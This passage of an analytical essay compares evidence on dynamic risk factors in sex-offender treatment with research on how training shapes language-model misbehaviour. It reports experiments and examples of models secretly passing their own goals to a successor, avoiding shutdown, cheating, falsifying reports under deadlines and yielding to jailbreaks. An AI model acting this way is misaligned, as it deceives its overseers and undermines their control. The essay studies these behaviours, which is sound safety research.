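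These figures adjust for each man's starting score, because a man with few problems has little room to improve but is also unlikely to reoffend. In *A psychometric examination of treatment change in a multisite sample*, Olver, Kingston and colleagues (2014) found that change on psychological tests had little relationship to reoffending until they adjusted for starting scores.

The 2021 results also show that a change in a factor can be linked to less reoffending even when the factor's level before treatment does not predict reoffending. Men who had more cognitive distortions before treatment, meaning beliefs that excuse their offenses, were no more likely to reoffend than men who had fewer. Yet men whose distortions lessened during treatment reoffended less. An assessor who chose treatment targets only by how well their levels before treatment predict reoffending would have left out cognitive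 distortions.

The evidence that each need has a separate effect is weaker. When the researchers entered changes on 16 of the items into one analysis, only four still predicted less reoffending: offense planning, impulsivity, a sexually deviant lifestyle and substance abuse. Men who improved in one area tended to improve in others, so broader improvement may account for much of a single item's apparent effect.

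The study also has no untreated group, so it cannot show that treatment caused the improvement or the lower reoffending. Suppose a prison treats 1,000 men with a program that has no effect on reoffending. Half of them are determined to stay out of prison, and 4% of these men reoffend, compared with 20% of the rest. The determined men also work harder in treatment, so 400 of them improve, compared with 100 of the others.

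Of the 500 men who improved, 36 reoffend (400 × 0.04 + 100 × 0.2). Of the 500 who did not improve, 84 reoffend (100 × 0.04 + 400 × 0.2). The men who improved reoffend at less than half the rate of the others, but the total of 120 is the same as it would have been without the program.

The raters in the real study did not know who had reoffended, so that knowledge could not have biased their ratings. But the staff who delivered the program rated about half of the men, and they may have rated men more favorably for cooperating.

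### The English prison program

*Impact evaluation of the prison-based Core Sex Offender Treatment Programme* (Mews, Di Bella and Purver, 2017) studied 2,562 men who started the program and 13,219 sexual offenders who did not. The program was a cognitive-behavioral course of about 180 hours for groups of eight men, and prisons in England and Wales had used it since 1992. The three Ministry of Justice analysts used 87 recorded facts, such as age and previous offenses, to estimate how likely each man was to enter treatment. They then compared treated men with untreated men who had been about equally likely to enter it, a method called propensity score matching.

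Over an average of 8.2 years, 10.0% of the treated men committed another sexual offense, compared with 8.0% of the matched untreated men. For offenses involving indecent images of children, the figures were 4.4% and 2.9%. The groups were similar on most other measures.

The treated men may have been more dangerous in ways the records did not show. When treatment places were short, managers gave some priority to men who showed signs of deviant sexual interests, and the analysts had no good data on those interests. Olver and colleagues warn more generally that matching men on static factors does not make them alike on dynamic ones.

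Mews and colleagues calculated how large such a hidden difference would have to be to change their conclusions. A factor that raised both the odds of entering treatment and the odds of reoffending by 48% would be enough to make the increase in sexual reoffending statistically insignificant. It would have to raise both by 122% to make the results compatible with a true reduction of 2 percentage points. An unrecorded factor that raised both by 48% is plausible, but one that raised both by 122% is less so. The evaluation is therefore fairly good evidence that the program did not greatly reduce sexual reoffending, and weaker evidence that it did harm.

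Earlier findings on whether psychological treatment reduces sexual reoffending are mixed. Mews and colleagues cite a 2012 review of randomized trials that found no effect, and three reviews that included nonrandomized studies and found a benefit. The reviews covered largely different studies, and one of the favorable ones included programs for adolescents, which tend to have better results.

### How scores can improve while offending doesn't

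Sexual reoffending is uncommon and can take years to come to light, so agencies look for a quicker way to judge a program. Corrective Services NSW, the prison and probation agency of New South Wales, Australia, gives the usual reasoning that if a program works by changing risk factors, then change in those factors during treatment gives an estimate of its effect on reoffending. The Scottish Government's 2018 evaluation of the program *Moving Forward Making Changes* found that participants' risk scores fell and their scores on related psychological traits improved, but the evaluators warned that they could not be sure the program was responsible.

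The English evaluation has no data on test scores, but the program's history shows how a man could score well on what the program targeted and be just as likely to reoffend. In the early years, staff spent much of the course increasing the men's empathy for victims and getting them to give an account of the offense that matched the victim's. The service later phased out these targets as researchers came to understand the risk factors for sexual reoffending better.

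The tests may also be poor. *Examination of the use of self-report psychometrics within sexual offender treatment* (Wakeling, 2014) covers the questionnaires that men in this program filled in about themselves. Wakeling, who was responsible for these questionnaires within the prison and probation service, found that they had limited value for predicting reoffending and that static factors generally predicted it better. Men in treatment also have a reason to give the answers staff want, because a good report may help them get released. Fukui's patients, who learned to express remorse while their conduct stayed the same, would probably have scored well on these questionnaires.

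Some improvement would happen without any program. Men who enter treatment at a bad time tend to look better when staff test them again, because bad times pass. Other improvement is real but depends on being in prison, where a man has no access to alcohol or potential victims, and it may not last after his release.

A program can also do harm that its tests don't measure. Mews and colleagues suggest that hearing other men's stories in a group may make offending seem more normal, or put men in touch with new sources of illegal material. If so, the course might improve a man's scores on attitude tests while giving him new opportunities to offend. The evaluation did not test this explanation.

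### Prediction, explanation and the choice of target

Even a risk factor that staff measure perfectly may be the wrong one to treat. Barabas, Dinakar and colleagues (2018), in *Interventions over Predictions*, describe an example from Prins and Reich. Heavy policing of a neighborhood leads to more arrests and makes residents resent the police. An assessment counts this resentment as an antisocial attitude, and the resentment predicts rearrest well. But a course that made residents feel better about the police would not reduce the number of patrols, so the arrests would continue. The example works partly because studies measure arrests or convictions instead of offending itself.

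Prins and Reich also distinguish the causes of crime from the causes of differences between people. If nearly everyone in a prison grew up poor, poverty cannot predict which of them will reoffend, even if it contributed to all of their crimes. Researchers looking for good predictors will miss such a cause and choose individual traits, which do vary within the group, so the best predictors are not necessarily the most important causes. Those traits can still be useful targets, since a probation officer can do little about poverty in a whole city.

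Tony Ward and colleagues raise a different objection, which Olver and colleagues summarize and respond to. Ward's group argues that a dynamic risk factor is a label for several things. Someone with "intimacy deficits", for example, might be anxious around other people, distrust women, or live somewhere with little chance of meeting a partner. Each problem calls for a different response, so a clinician who knows only that the label applies does not know what to treat. Ward's group would instead look for the biological, psychological and social processes behind each label.

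Olver and colleagues reply that this approach allows so many possible explanations that clinicians would end up relying on their own judgment, the least accurate form of assessment. This is a good practical reason to keep the existing scales, but it does not show that the labels name causes. Their own results give Ward's group some support. Before treatment, the men's problems fell into three broad groups, while the changes during treatment fell into only two, which suggests that improvement is not simply a reduction in the original problems. *Cumulative Risk as a Marker of Social Context* describes a similar puzzle in research on crime generally. The number of risk factors a person has often seems to matter more than which ones they are, which would be surprising if each factor were a separate cause.

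Barabas and colleagues conclude that assessment should mainly aim to find interventions that work. The usual statistical methods choose factors by how much they improve a forecast, and more powerful machine learning would improve the forecast without explaining it. Barabas and colleagues would use such methods only to suggest possible causes, then test each one with an experiment, or with careful matching where an experiment is impossible. They cite a survey which found that only 16% of evaluations of criminal justice interventions in the United States used random assignment.

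Their proposal sets the right standard for the third claim, but it is hard to meet because a separate trial for each need would require many participants and years of follow-up. Developers of language models can test a change more easily. They can run the same model on the same task with and without the change, as Ozer and Nti did when they added an instruction and the cheating stopped, and they can repeat the comparison hundreds of times without waiting years for the outcome. They still have to check that the model behaves the same way in use as it does in tests.

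## What fixed and modifiable can mean for a language model

A cause of unsafe behavior in a language model is fixed only for a particular actor, with a particular method and budget. Criminologists can call a person's past convictions static because no one can give that person a different past. A developer can do something close to this with a language model by starting again from random parameters and training on different text, so nothing in a model's history is fixed in the way a criminal record is.

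Whether a cause is modifiable depends on budget as much as access. Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Pretraining*, trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on different mixes of text about AI, and each run took about 20,000 hours on an H100, an AI chip. Li, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models*, trained models of about 1 billion parameters on far less text, and each run took at most 192 H100-hours. A university group can therefore vary the pretraining text of a small model but has to treat the pretraining of a large commercial one as fixed. Developers can also change the same tendency with less compute. Tice and colleagues got most of the benefit of their added text by putting it only in midtraining, the last tenth of base-model training.

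| Driver | Developer | Customer who fine-tunes and runs a product | Operator who cannot fine-tune | User |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining text | Modifiable, for the price of a new run | Fixed | Fixed | Fixed |
| Post-training examples | Modifiable | Can add examples but not remove the developer's | Fixed | Fixed |
| Standing instructions and tools | Sets the defaults | Modifiable | Modifiable | Mostly fixed |
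| Pressure in the task, such as a deadline | Mostly fixed | Partly modifiable | Partly modifiable | Modifiable |

The table lists causes, but an actor who cannot change a cause may still be able to change its effect. For example, an operator's instruction can suppress a habit the model learned in pretraining.

### Where a tendency came from and how easily it changes

Li and colleagues found a case in which more exposure to toxic text during pretraining made a model's toxicity easier to control. They trained models on a constant amount of clean web text plus varying amounts of text from 4chan, an online forum known for abusive content, which made up as much as 25% of the total. The more 4chan text a base model had learned from, the more toxic its output was. The researchers then steered the models by shifting some of their activations, the numbers a network computes while it writes, in a chosen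 direction. With steering, the models that had learned from a moderate amount of 4chan text were less toxic than those that had seen none. Li and colleagues attribute this to a clearer internal representation of toxicity, which steering can target without disturbing much else. The models were small. Steering also requires access to a model's internals, so this tendency is modifiable for a developer but not for someone who only sends requests.

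Other tendencies from pretraining are harder to change. In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) measured 32 cognitive biases, such as preferring a treatment with a 90% survival rate to one with a 10% mortality rate. Fine-tuning a model on a different dataset changed its overall pattern of biases relatively little.

Tendencies from fine-tuning also vary in how easily further training changes them. In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods*, Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned models on one narrow kind of harmful answer, such as bad medical advice, and the models then misbehaved on unrelated requests too. Further fine-tuning on good answers brought the misbehavior close to zero in most cases, even when those answers involved a different topic and kind of task. By contrast, in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness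 Optimization in LLM Agents*, Plaut (2026) trained four models to use tools more carefully, then trained them to be more helpful, and found that 84% of the safety gain remained.

These two results do not show that bad habits are easier to remove than good ones, because Askin and colleagues were trying to undo the earlier training, while Plaut's second round of training had a different goal. To compare tendencies fairly, researchers need to say which intervention they used, how much of it they applied, and what happened to the model afterward.

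### A working definition of modifiability

Modifiability can be defined as the change in the log-odds of a behavior on held-out tests, per unit of intervention, that remains after further training. The odds of a behavior are p/(1 − p), where p is its rate, and the log-odds L are the natural logarithm of the odds. A developer makes two copies of a model, applies d units of the intervention to one copy, and then gives both copies the same further training. Modifiability is then

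M = (L of the untreated copy − L of the treated copy) / d

and a positive value means that the intervention reduced the behavior. Suppose the intervention is 2,000 fine-tuning examples. After the further training, the untreated copy misbehaves in 50% of held-out tests and the treated copy in 20%. Their odds are 1 and 0.25, so L is 0 and −1.39, and M is 0.69 per thousand examples. In plainer terms, each thousand examples halved the odds.

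The definition uses log-odds because equal changes in percentage points can be very different changes in odds. *Propensity Inference* (Järviniemi, Makins and colleagues, 2026) points out that a rise from 1% to 5% and a rise from 50% to 54% are both four points. The first multiplies the odds by 5.2 and the second by 1.2. The number of real incidents still depends on the plain rate, so developers should report it alongside the log-odds.

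Log-odds are also undefined when the rate is zero. Ozer and Nti saw no cheating in 280 attempts with their clarifying instruction, but a model that cheats 1% of the time could produce the same result, so we can calculate only a minimum effect. If we treat the attempts as independent, the instruction cut the odds of cheating by a factor of at least several hundred.

The definition includes held-out tests because an intervention may work on the examples used to develop it but fail on others. *Consistency Training Suppresses Cue Following Without Teaching Cue Selectivity* (Gupta, Zhang and Jin, 2026) compares four methods for making models less easily swayed by a user's hint, such as "I believe the answer is B". Each method trains a model to answer the same way with and without the hint. All four reduced the influence of the hint used in training, but they had less effect on five other kinds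 of misleading cue. The trained models also became about as reluctant to follow correct hints as wrong ones, a drawback that a test with only wrong hints would not have revealed.

Researchers can also fit the test to the behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues at first saw almost no misbehavior, so they adjusted their scenarios until some appeared. Suppose a researcher adjusts a scenario in which the model faces replacement, stops when the model misbehaves, and then removes the threat. The misbehavior will probably decline even if the threat had no effect, because the researcher selected a scenario in which the rate happened to be high. To reduce this problem, which they call circular analysis, Järviniemi and colleagues tried their adjustments on randomly chosen versions of each scenario and randomly chosen models. Plaut took a similar precaution by training on 72 simulated tasks and testing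 on another 72, with a different model as the grader.

The unit of intervention is the least precise part of the definition. It could be a thousand examples, an hour of computing or a sentence of instructions, and these can be compared only by cost. The effect may also level off, so a figure measured on the first thousand examples may not hold for the tenth thousand. Modifiability is therefore a fair way to compare two tendencies under the same intervention, or two interventions with the same cost, but a tendency has no single modifiability figure that holds for every method.

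The last part of the definition excludes changes that soon wear off. In *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models*, de la Fuente and Conmy (2026) took two versions of a model that other researchers had trained to avoid harmful actions in simulated scenarios, and trained both further on ordinary questions and answers unrelated to safety. One version had learned to avoid harmful actions from fine-tuning alone, while the other was first midtrained on related documents. At its worst point, the first version had lost 88% of its improvement and the second 39%. They ran the experiment only once per version, so the direction of the gap is more certain than its size.

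Plaut expresses persistence as a formula. If S is the safety score, then

persistence = (S after safety then helpfulness training − S after helpfulness training alone) / (S after safety training alone − S after helpfulness training alone)

and a value of 1 means that the whole gain survived. Persistence is a share, so a tendency that hardly moved could still score 1. That is why the definition of modifiability counts the amount that remains.

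Both formulas compare the treated model with one that had the same later training but not the treatment. This comparison mattered in Gupta and colleagues' experiment, where trained versions of Gemma, a small Google model, seemed to lose between 19% and 45% of their improvement after 125 steps of harmless fine-tuning. The same fine-tuning also made the untreated model more likely to follow hints. After subtracting that increase, the researchers could not distinguish the losses from chance.

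### Testing whether a driver is a cause

By Kraemer's standard, a driver counts as a cause only after someone has changed it and the behavior has changed as a result. The most direct test is to train matched models that differ in only one respect. De la Fuente and Conmy did this with a harmless habit, putting the final answer in a box. They fine-tuned a model on math solutions with boxed answers, and it boxed 10.3% of its answers to questions unrelated to math. A matched model, whose training examples each began with a sentence stating the rule, boxed 94.5%.

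The model trained with the stated rule generalized best, but much of the improvement did not depend on learning the reason for the behavior. The researchers also trained a version in which an irrelevant sentence replaced the rule, and it boxed 62.5% of its answers. They cannot explain why. Comparisons of matched models therefore need a control of this kind, similar to a placebo in a drug trial.

Matched pretraining runs cost far more, and Itzhak and colleagues rejected them as unrealistic. Instead, they fine-tuned two existing base models on each of two datasets, three times per combination, and checked which of the resulting models had similar biases. Models with the same base were more alike than models with the same fine-tuning data. On a scale where 1 is perfect separation, grouping by base scored 0.104 and grouping by dataset scored 0.028. Both scores are low, so even the base does not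 explain most of the variation. The two bases differed in design as well as pretraining text, so the experiment shows that the base matters but not which of its features is responsible.

Another test is to remove the suspected ingredient and train again. Researchers at Google DeepMind reported in 2026 that when they filtered examples with undesirable properties out of the fine-tuning data for Gemini, the company's main model, the unwanted traits often remained. One possible reason is that other examples carry the same trait less visibly. Askin and colleagues trained models on harmless prompts with a misaligned model as the teacher, and the misalignment passed to the students. So if a behavior persists after examples are removed, those examples may still have been a cause, because others could have had the same effect. Adding an ingredient can show that it is able to produce a behavior, but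 not that it did so in an existing model.

Researchers can also compare saved versions of the same model from before and after a training stage. Google DeepMind applied only the supervised fine-tuning stage to a pretrained Gemini model and concluded that most of Gemini's safety-relevant properties seem to come from pretraining and this stage together, not from reinforcement learning. Its researchers caution against extending the finding to other model families. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) reports strong biases in the activations of narrowly fine-tuned models, which a researcher can use to work out what the fine-tuning was about.

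Comparing a model before and after training overstates the effect of the training data. One method that Gupta and colleagues tested trains the model on questions containing a hint, using its own answers to the same questions without the hint as targets. They also ran a version without hints, in which the model was trained only to reproduce its own answers. On Gemma, this achieved two thirds of the reduction from the hinted version for the trained hint, but on Llama, a model from Meta, it made the problem worse.

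Gupta and colleagues then checked whether the training had removed the mechanism behind the behavior. They knew that hints reach the answer through a few attention heads, components that move information between parts of the text. In cases where a hint still misled the model after training, they reset those heads to the values they had without the hint. This corrected 60% to 91% of the errors, while resetting random heads corrected at most 12%. The training had weakened the model's disposition to follow hints, but the mechanism behind it was still in use. This gives some support to the objection that fixed and modifiable causes are entangled.

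### Fine-tuning's share of a single response

The tests so far compare rates over many responses. Nuti, Franzmeyer and Henriques (2025), in *TuCo*, propose a measure for a single response, which they call the tuning contribution. A language model processes text in layers, and each layer adds its output to a running total. At each layer, they feed the tuned model's current total into the matching layer of the base model. They count the base layer's output as the pretraining part, and whatever the tuned layer adds beyond it as the fine-tuning part. They then sum each part over all the layers at the last token of the prompt:

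TuCo = ‖F‖ / (‖P‖ + ‖F‖)

Here P is the summed pretraining part, F is the summed fine-tuning part, and the bars mean the size of each, measured as the sum of its absolute values. If P has size 70 and F has size 30, TuCo is 0.3.

Nuti and colleagues also multiplied the fine-tuning part by factors between 0.75 and 1.25 while the model was running. In one version of Llama 2, increasing it by 25% raised agreement with Christian beliefs by 24%. This is good evidence that the part they isolated affects behavior, because they changed it and observed the result. Three kinds of jailbreak (prompts designed to get around a model's safety training) lowered TuCo. TuCo separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUC of 0.87 in that version of Llama 2, but only 0.66 in another model.

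However, TuCo measures the size of fine-tuning's contribution to a response, which is a poor guide to whether fine-tuning caused the behavior. A small contribution could switch the model from refusing to complying, and a large one could change only the tone. The contributions of pretraining and fine-tuning are also not fully separate, because fine-tuning in the early layers changes what the later pretraining parts receive. Someone investigating a harmful response could use TuCo to check whether fine-tuning's contribution was unusually small on that prompt, but not to work out how far each training stage was responsible. Calculating TuCo also requires the base model, which customers of a closed model do not have.

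### A scale for the tendency itself

A rate of misbehavior depends on both the model and the test. The formula from Romero-Alvarado and colleagues, which the first section introduced in a simpler form, tries to separate the two. In full, the chance of success on a task is

P = σ(a′(θ − l)) · σ(a′(u − θ)) / σ(a′r)²

where θ is again the model's tendency, and r is half the distance between the task's limits, l and u. The steepness a′ equals a + e^(1/r) − 1, so it increases when the band is narrow. Dividing by σ(a′r)² sets the peak at 1, and the chance at each limit is close to 0.5. If u is infinite, too much of the tendency never hurts, and the formula becomes the standard one for ability.

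On a task that tolerates risk aversion between −3 and 1, with a = 1, a model at θ = 0 succeeds about 90% of the time, a model at θ = 1 about 54%, and a model at θ = 2 about 17%. Raising θ from −1 to 0 lowers success only from 100% to 90%, though the shift is the same size as the one from 0 to 1. A developer who sees a small change in the success rate therefore can't tell whether the tendency barely changed or the task tolerated a larger change.

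To estimate θ, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues had a language model set the limits for about 250 questions per trait, then chose the θ that made the observed pattern of right and wrong answers most likely. They repeated this under seven instructions, each calling for a different level of the trait. For most models and traits, the correlation between the level requested and the level measured was 0.9 or higher, but for one model's introversion it was only 0.12. A high correlation shows that the tendency moves steadily with the instruction, but modifiability concerns how far it moves, which the correlation doesn't measure.

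Adding propensities to capabilities improved forecasts only slightly. On benchmarks not used to fit the predictions, AUC rose for 10 of 12 models, and the average gain was 0.019. The formula has one θ per model and instruction, so it assumes that the tendency stays the same from task to task. If a deadline changes the tendency, the formula needs a second θ for that model, and the first will not predict it.

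### An invented example with two mixes of each kind

Suppose a developer has two pretraining mixes, A and B, and two fine-tuning mixes, a standard one and a better one. It trains a model on each of the four combinations and measures how often each model falsifies a report after failing a task. It then repeats the test on the models pretrained on mix A, this time giving the task an urgent deadline.

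| Context | Pretraining mix | Standard fine-tuning | Better fine-tuning | Odds ratio, better to standard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | A | 20% | 5% | 0.21 |
| Neutral | B | 5% | 1% | 0.19 |
| Deadline | A | 50% | 35% | 0.54 |

For the first row, the odds are 0.20/0.80 = 0.25 with standard fine-tuning and 0.05/0.95 = 0.053 with the better fine-tuning mix, so the odds ratio is 0.053/0.25 = 0.21. In the neutral context, the better fine-tuning mix works about equally well on both pretraining mixes because the odds ratios are almost the same, even though it lowers the rate by 15 percentage points on mix A and only 4 on mix B. Switching from pretraining mix A to B also has a similar effect with either kind of fine-tuning, with an odds ratio of 0.21 for standard fine-tuning and 0.19 for the better mix.

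With the deadline, better fine-tuning again removes 15 points on mix A, but the odds fall by a factor of less than 2, from 1 to 0.54, compared with almost 5 in the neutral context. This difference between the factors is an interaction, meaning the effect of one driver depends on the level of another.

If the developer averages the two contexts, the falsification rate for mix A falls from 35% to 20%, an odds ratio of 0.46. This average understates the improvement in the neutral context and overstates it under the deadline. A developer who saw only the average might relax the safeguards on urgent tasks, where the model still falsifies more than a third of its reports.

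The developer also can't work out the missing row from the others. If switching to mix B helped as much under the deadline as it does in the neutral context, the rate with standard fine-tuning would be about 17%. But the deadline changes the effect of fine-tuning, so it could change the effect of pretraining too. In this example, the operator has the least access to the model but the most effective intervention. It can't change either mix, but removing the deadline lowers the rate for the better model on mix A from 35% to 5%, an odds ratio of 0.10.

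Gupta and colleagues found a real interaction of this kind. One of their methods removed 82% of the harmful influence of hints on Llama when the hint came before the answer options, but only 17% when it came after them. They had matched the hints so that the untreated model followed both sets about equally often. They also cite a study by Africa and Mani in which similar training increased flattery in models that were already inclined to flatter users. The starting model can therefore determine whether an intervention helps or harms.

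### What copies make possible and what they cannot replace

These tests are possible because a developer can treat one copy of a model and leave an identical copy alone. The evaluators of the English prison program could only compare matched groups, which might have differed in ways nobody recorded. A developer can also reset a model so that each test starts from the same parameters and an empty context, whereas a person who fills in the same questionnaire twice may remember their earlier answers.

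Repeated testing makes rare behavior measurable. A model that misbehaves 1% of the time has more than a one-in-three chance of completing 100 attempts without an incident, so a short test can easily miss the behavior. Järviniemi and colleagues collected over 600,000 samples from 23 models. But repeated tests of one model provide evidence only about that model. Training also involves chance, such as the order of the examples, so the same data can produce somewhat different models. Itzhak and colleagues found that some biases were close to zero after one training run and much stronger after another. Developers who want to know what a training mix does therefore have to repeat the training as well as the test.

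Developers lack a long record of real outcomes. The prison studies tracked reoffending for years after treatment, but in most of the experiments in this section, the outcome is an answer to a test question or another model's grade for a simulated task. Criminologists can use their long records to measure how well the LSI-R predicts later offending. To do the same for a propensity test, researchers would need many models with known scores and a reliable count of the harm each later caused in use. Developers also keep replacing their models, and an old model's record may not apply to a new one with different pretraining or fine-tuning.

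## What pretraining leaves in a model and how firmly

Pretraining leaves a model with both tendencies and knowledge, and the knowledge may be harder to change. Developers can often weaken a bad tendency by training the model on better examples, because it has usually learned from text what better behavior looks like. If a model knows how to make a nerve agent, developers can train it to refuse questions about it, but the model may still have the knowledge.

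### How text about AI affects a model's choices

The web contains many descriptions of AI systems that deceive people or seize power, from science fiction to safety research. Tice and colleagues tested whether training on such text leads models to make bad choices. They trained four models of 6.9 billion parameters, each on 500 billion tokens in pretraining and 50 billion in midtraining. They trained the first on ordinary web text and the second on web text filtered by keyword to remove most text about AI. For the third and fourth, they added synthetic documents, such as invented news stories and research papers, to ordinary text. These documents made up about 1% of the total, and each describes an AI facing a high-stakes decision. The AI takes the harmful action in the third model's documents and the safe one in the fourth's.

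The test has 4,174 scenarios, each with two possible actions. In one scenario, the model is designing its successor and can either give it the developers' goals or secretly give it the model's own. The bad action usually has some practical appeal, such as avoiding shutdown. Tice and colleagues wrote documents to match 2,671 of the scenarios and held out the other 1,503, which were based on a textbook, for testing. They measured how often each base model chose the bad action. Then they gave all four models the same post-training, which used 2.15 million example conversations followed by 270,000 pairs of better and worse answers. Afterward they measured again on the matched scenarios.

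| Text about AI in training | Base model, matched scenarios | Base model, held-out scenarios | After post-training | After post-training, when told to be helpful, honest and harmless |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 45% | 40% | 35% | 34% |
| Mostly filtered out | 31% | 22% | 31% | 28% |
| Ordinary plus badly behaved AI | 51% | 40% | 27% | 21% |
| Ordinary plus well-behaved AI | 9% | 6% | 13% | 9% |

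The documents about well-behaved AI had by far the largest effect, and it carried over to the held-out scenarios. Filtering helped much less. Post-training narrowed the gap between the first and fourth models but didn't close it. The added documents cut the odds of a bad choice by a factor of about 8 in the base model and about 3.5 after post-training. The base models also differed in traits such as narcissism, as measured by a personality test, but post-training removed most of those differences.

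The fourth model got slightly worse during post-training, from 9% to 13%. Tice and colleagues think this is because the safety examples in post-training covered misuse, such as toxic requests, but not deception or power-seeking.

The result for the third model, which was trained with extra documents about badly behaved AI, is harder to explain. Before post-training, it behaved slightly worse than the model trained only on ordinary text, but afterward it chose the bad action less often. A developer who compared only the base models would have picked the wrong one. The experiment with 4chan text had a similar outcome, and Tice and colleagues suggest a similar reason: early exposure to bad behavior may make that behavior easier to target in post-training. Timing also seems to matter. When they added the documents about badly behaved AI only in midtraining, or only in a final 1 billion tokens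 after it, the rates after post-training were 45% and 46%, compared with 35% for the ordinary model. They trained each model only once, so some of these differences could be due to chance.

Documents about well-behaved AI also worked when they were added late in training. After post-training, the rate was 13% for a model that saw them throughout, 15% for one that saw them only in the final 1 billion tokens, and 24% for one that saw them only in midtraining. Midtraining alone gave about half the benefit of including them throughout, or four-fifths when the instructions told the model to be helpful, honest and harmless. Both late versions used roughly a tenth as many synthetic tokens as the full version. A developer with a finished base model can offset much of what ordinary pretraining left in it without repeating pretraining.

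The ordinary base model's 45% may reflect confusion more than any preference for bad actions. A model that guesses between two options chooses the bad one half the time, so 45% is close to guessing, and the third model's 51% is no different from guessing. The ordinary model was also the most inclined to favor one answer position. Because the researchers averaged over both answer orders, a model that always picked the first answer would score exactly 50%.

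The approved answer is also easy to spot. GPT-5.2, an OpenAI model, chose the bad action less than 1% of the time when told to be helpful, honest and harmless, and 99% of the time when told to answer as a misaligned AI would. A low rate of bad choices shows that a model can identify the approved answer and gives it, which is weak evidence about what it would do in a long task with real tools.

More conventional training can reach similar scores. OLMo-3 7B, an open model of about the same size, chose the bad action 15% of the time. Its developers used different pretraining data and an extra stage of post-training, so it is unclear which stage accounts for the result. The effect of the documents may also be narrow. Fiction about friendly AI characters helped much less than documents written to match the scenarios, and none of the four models resisted emergent misalignment when the researchers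 later fine-tuned them on harmful advice.

### Whether models drift back toward pretraining

Post-training might bend a model away from its pretrained behavior only for a while. Ji, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Resist Alignment*, use the word elasticity for a tendency to return to that behavior after further fine-tuning. Their theory treats a model as a program that compresses its training data. A program of limited size can't compress everything equally well, so when new data arrives, the fit to small datasets suffers most:

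|D₁| · Δ₁ = |D₂| · Δ₂

Here |D₁| and |D₂| are the sizes of the pretraining and alignment datasets, and Δ₁ and Δ₂ are how far the model's output moves from each. Ji and colleagues compare this to two springs joined end to end, where the same pull stretches the weaker spring further. The K2 Team's largest model trained on about 46 times as many tokens in pretraining as in supervised post-training. If the theory holds, a little new training would move that model roughly 46 times as far from its post-training data as from its pretraining data.

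Ji and colleagues tested the idea in two ways. They fine-tuned base models in stages, saved a copy after each stage, and trained the copies to imitate one another. Later copies learned to imitate earlier ones more easily than the reverse in every comparison, although some differences were tiny, such as an error of 0.1719 against 0.1721. They also fine-tuned models on between 1,000 and 10,000 good examples, followed by 100 to 2,000 bad ones. Models that had learned from more good examples got worse faster at first and then leveled off. This initial decline was steeper in larger models and in models with more pretraining.

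These experiments show that a small amount of opposing training can undo a larger amount of fine-tuning. They are weaker evidence that pretraining causes the model to revert. The theory pools all the data regardless of the order in which the model learns from it, but order clearly mattered in Tice and colleagues' experiments. Half a billion tokens about well-behaved AI at the very end of training reduced the base model's rate of bad choices to 1%, while eleven times as many tokens spread throughout training reduced it to 9%.

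Tice and colleagues also tested for elasticity directly by training their finished models on another 728 million tokens of multiple-choice questions and Python code. The models generally kept the rates they had after post-training. Ji and colleagues had run a harsher test, using bad examples that opposed the earlier training instead of unrelated material. But their theory predicts some drift under any further training, so the result from Tice and colleagues counts against it.

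Huang, Chen and Dong (2026), in *Alignment Dynamics in LLM Fine-Tuning*, offer an explanation in which pretraining has no special role. They divide the effect of a fine-tuning step on a model's safety into a driving force, which depends on the new examples, and a rebound force, which depends only on the model's current state. In the simplest version of their formula,

rebound = −S · C₊ + (1 − S) · C₋

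where S is the chance that the model's answer will turn out safe. C₊ and C₋ measure how far the model's safe and unsafe answers are concentrated on a few possible next tokens. If both are 0.5, the rebound is −0.4 for a model that is safe 90% of the time and +0.4 for a model that is safe 10% of the time. The force pushes both models toward the middle, whatever their pretraining was like.

The paper's experiments on small open models are consistent with this. Models fine-tuned to be safe quickly lost their safety when trained on unsafe answers, and models fine-tuned to misbehave quickly stopped when trained on good ones. Models whose safety examples all followed one template lost their safety faster than models with varied examples, even when the later training had nothing to do with safety. A developer can therefore make a tendency more durable by training it with more varied examples.

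Huang and colleagues then undid the safety training until the models scored about as they had at the start, and trained them for safety again. Models whose first round of safety training was longer relearned faster, although they behaved no differently from the others before the second round. A pull toward pretraining does not explain this. However, the researchers can't measure either force in a full-sized language model, so the experiments are consistent with their theory but don't confirm its details.

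*Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) describes a comparable effect of late pretraining. After supervised fine-tuning, its models matched in how often they refused harmful requests, how well they followed instructions and how capable they were. The same further training then weakened refusal by different amounts, depending on the data used at the end of each model's pretraining. Two models can therefore pass the same propensity evaluation and still differ in how easily further training changes them.

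### Characters learned from text

*The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) explains the influence of pretraining in terms of characters. To predict text well, a model has to learn the behavior of many different people, fictional characters and AI systems. Post-training then selects and refines one character, the helpful assistant. Each training example is evidence about who that assistant is, so training on an answer makes the assistant more like a character who would give it.

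Several experiments fit this account. In one, researchers trained a model on many versions of the statement that an assistant called Pangolin responds in German. When told to answer as Pangolin, the model used German, though it had seen no examples of Pangolin doing so. In another, researchers found an internal pattern of activity that controlled much of the misbehavior in a model with emergent misalignment. The same pattern appeared when the model processed quotations from morally dubious characters in pretraining documents, so fine-tuning seems to have strengthened a pattern the model had already learned in pretraining.

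The account implies that post-training can easily bring out a trait that belongs to a familiar character, and that related traits will come with it. Traits that few characters have should be harder to instill. Marks and colleagues' examples are being comfortable with being switched off and having no lasting memory. They recommend adding new role models for these traits to pretraining or midtraining. Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) tried something similar in *Model Spec Midtraining*, using synthetic documents about a model's intended values.

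The account also implies that the same answer can teach a model different things depending on the prompt. Training a model to write insecure code can make it misbehave broadly, but the effect disappears if the prompts in the training examples explicitly ask for insecure code. In that case, writing insecure code is a sign of following instructions rather than malice.

Marks and colleagues cite Tice and colleagues as support for the persona account, saying that more text about badly behaved AI produces a worse assistant. This was true only when the text came late in training. The model trained on it throughout pretraining ended up better than the ordinary model, which the persona account doesn't predict.

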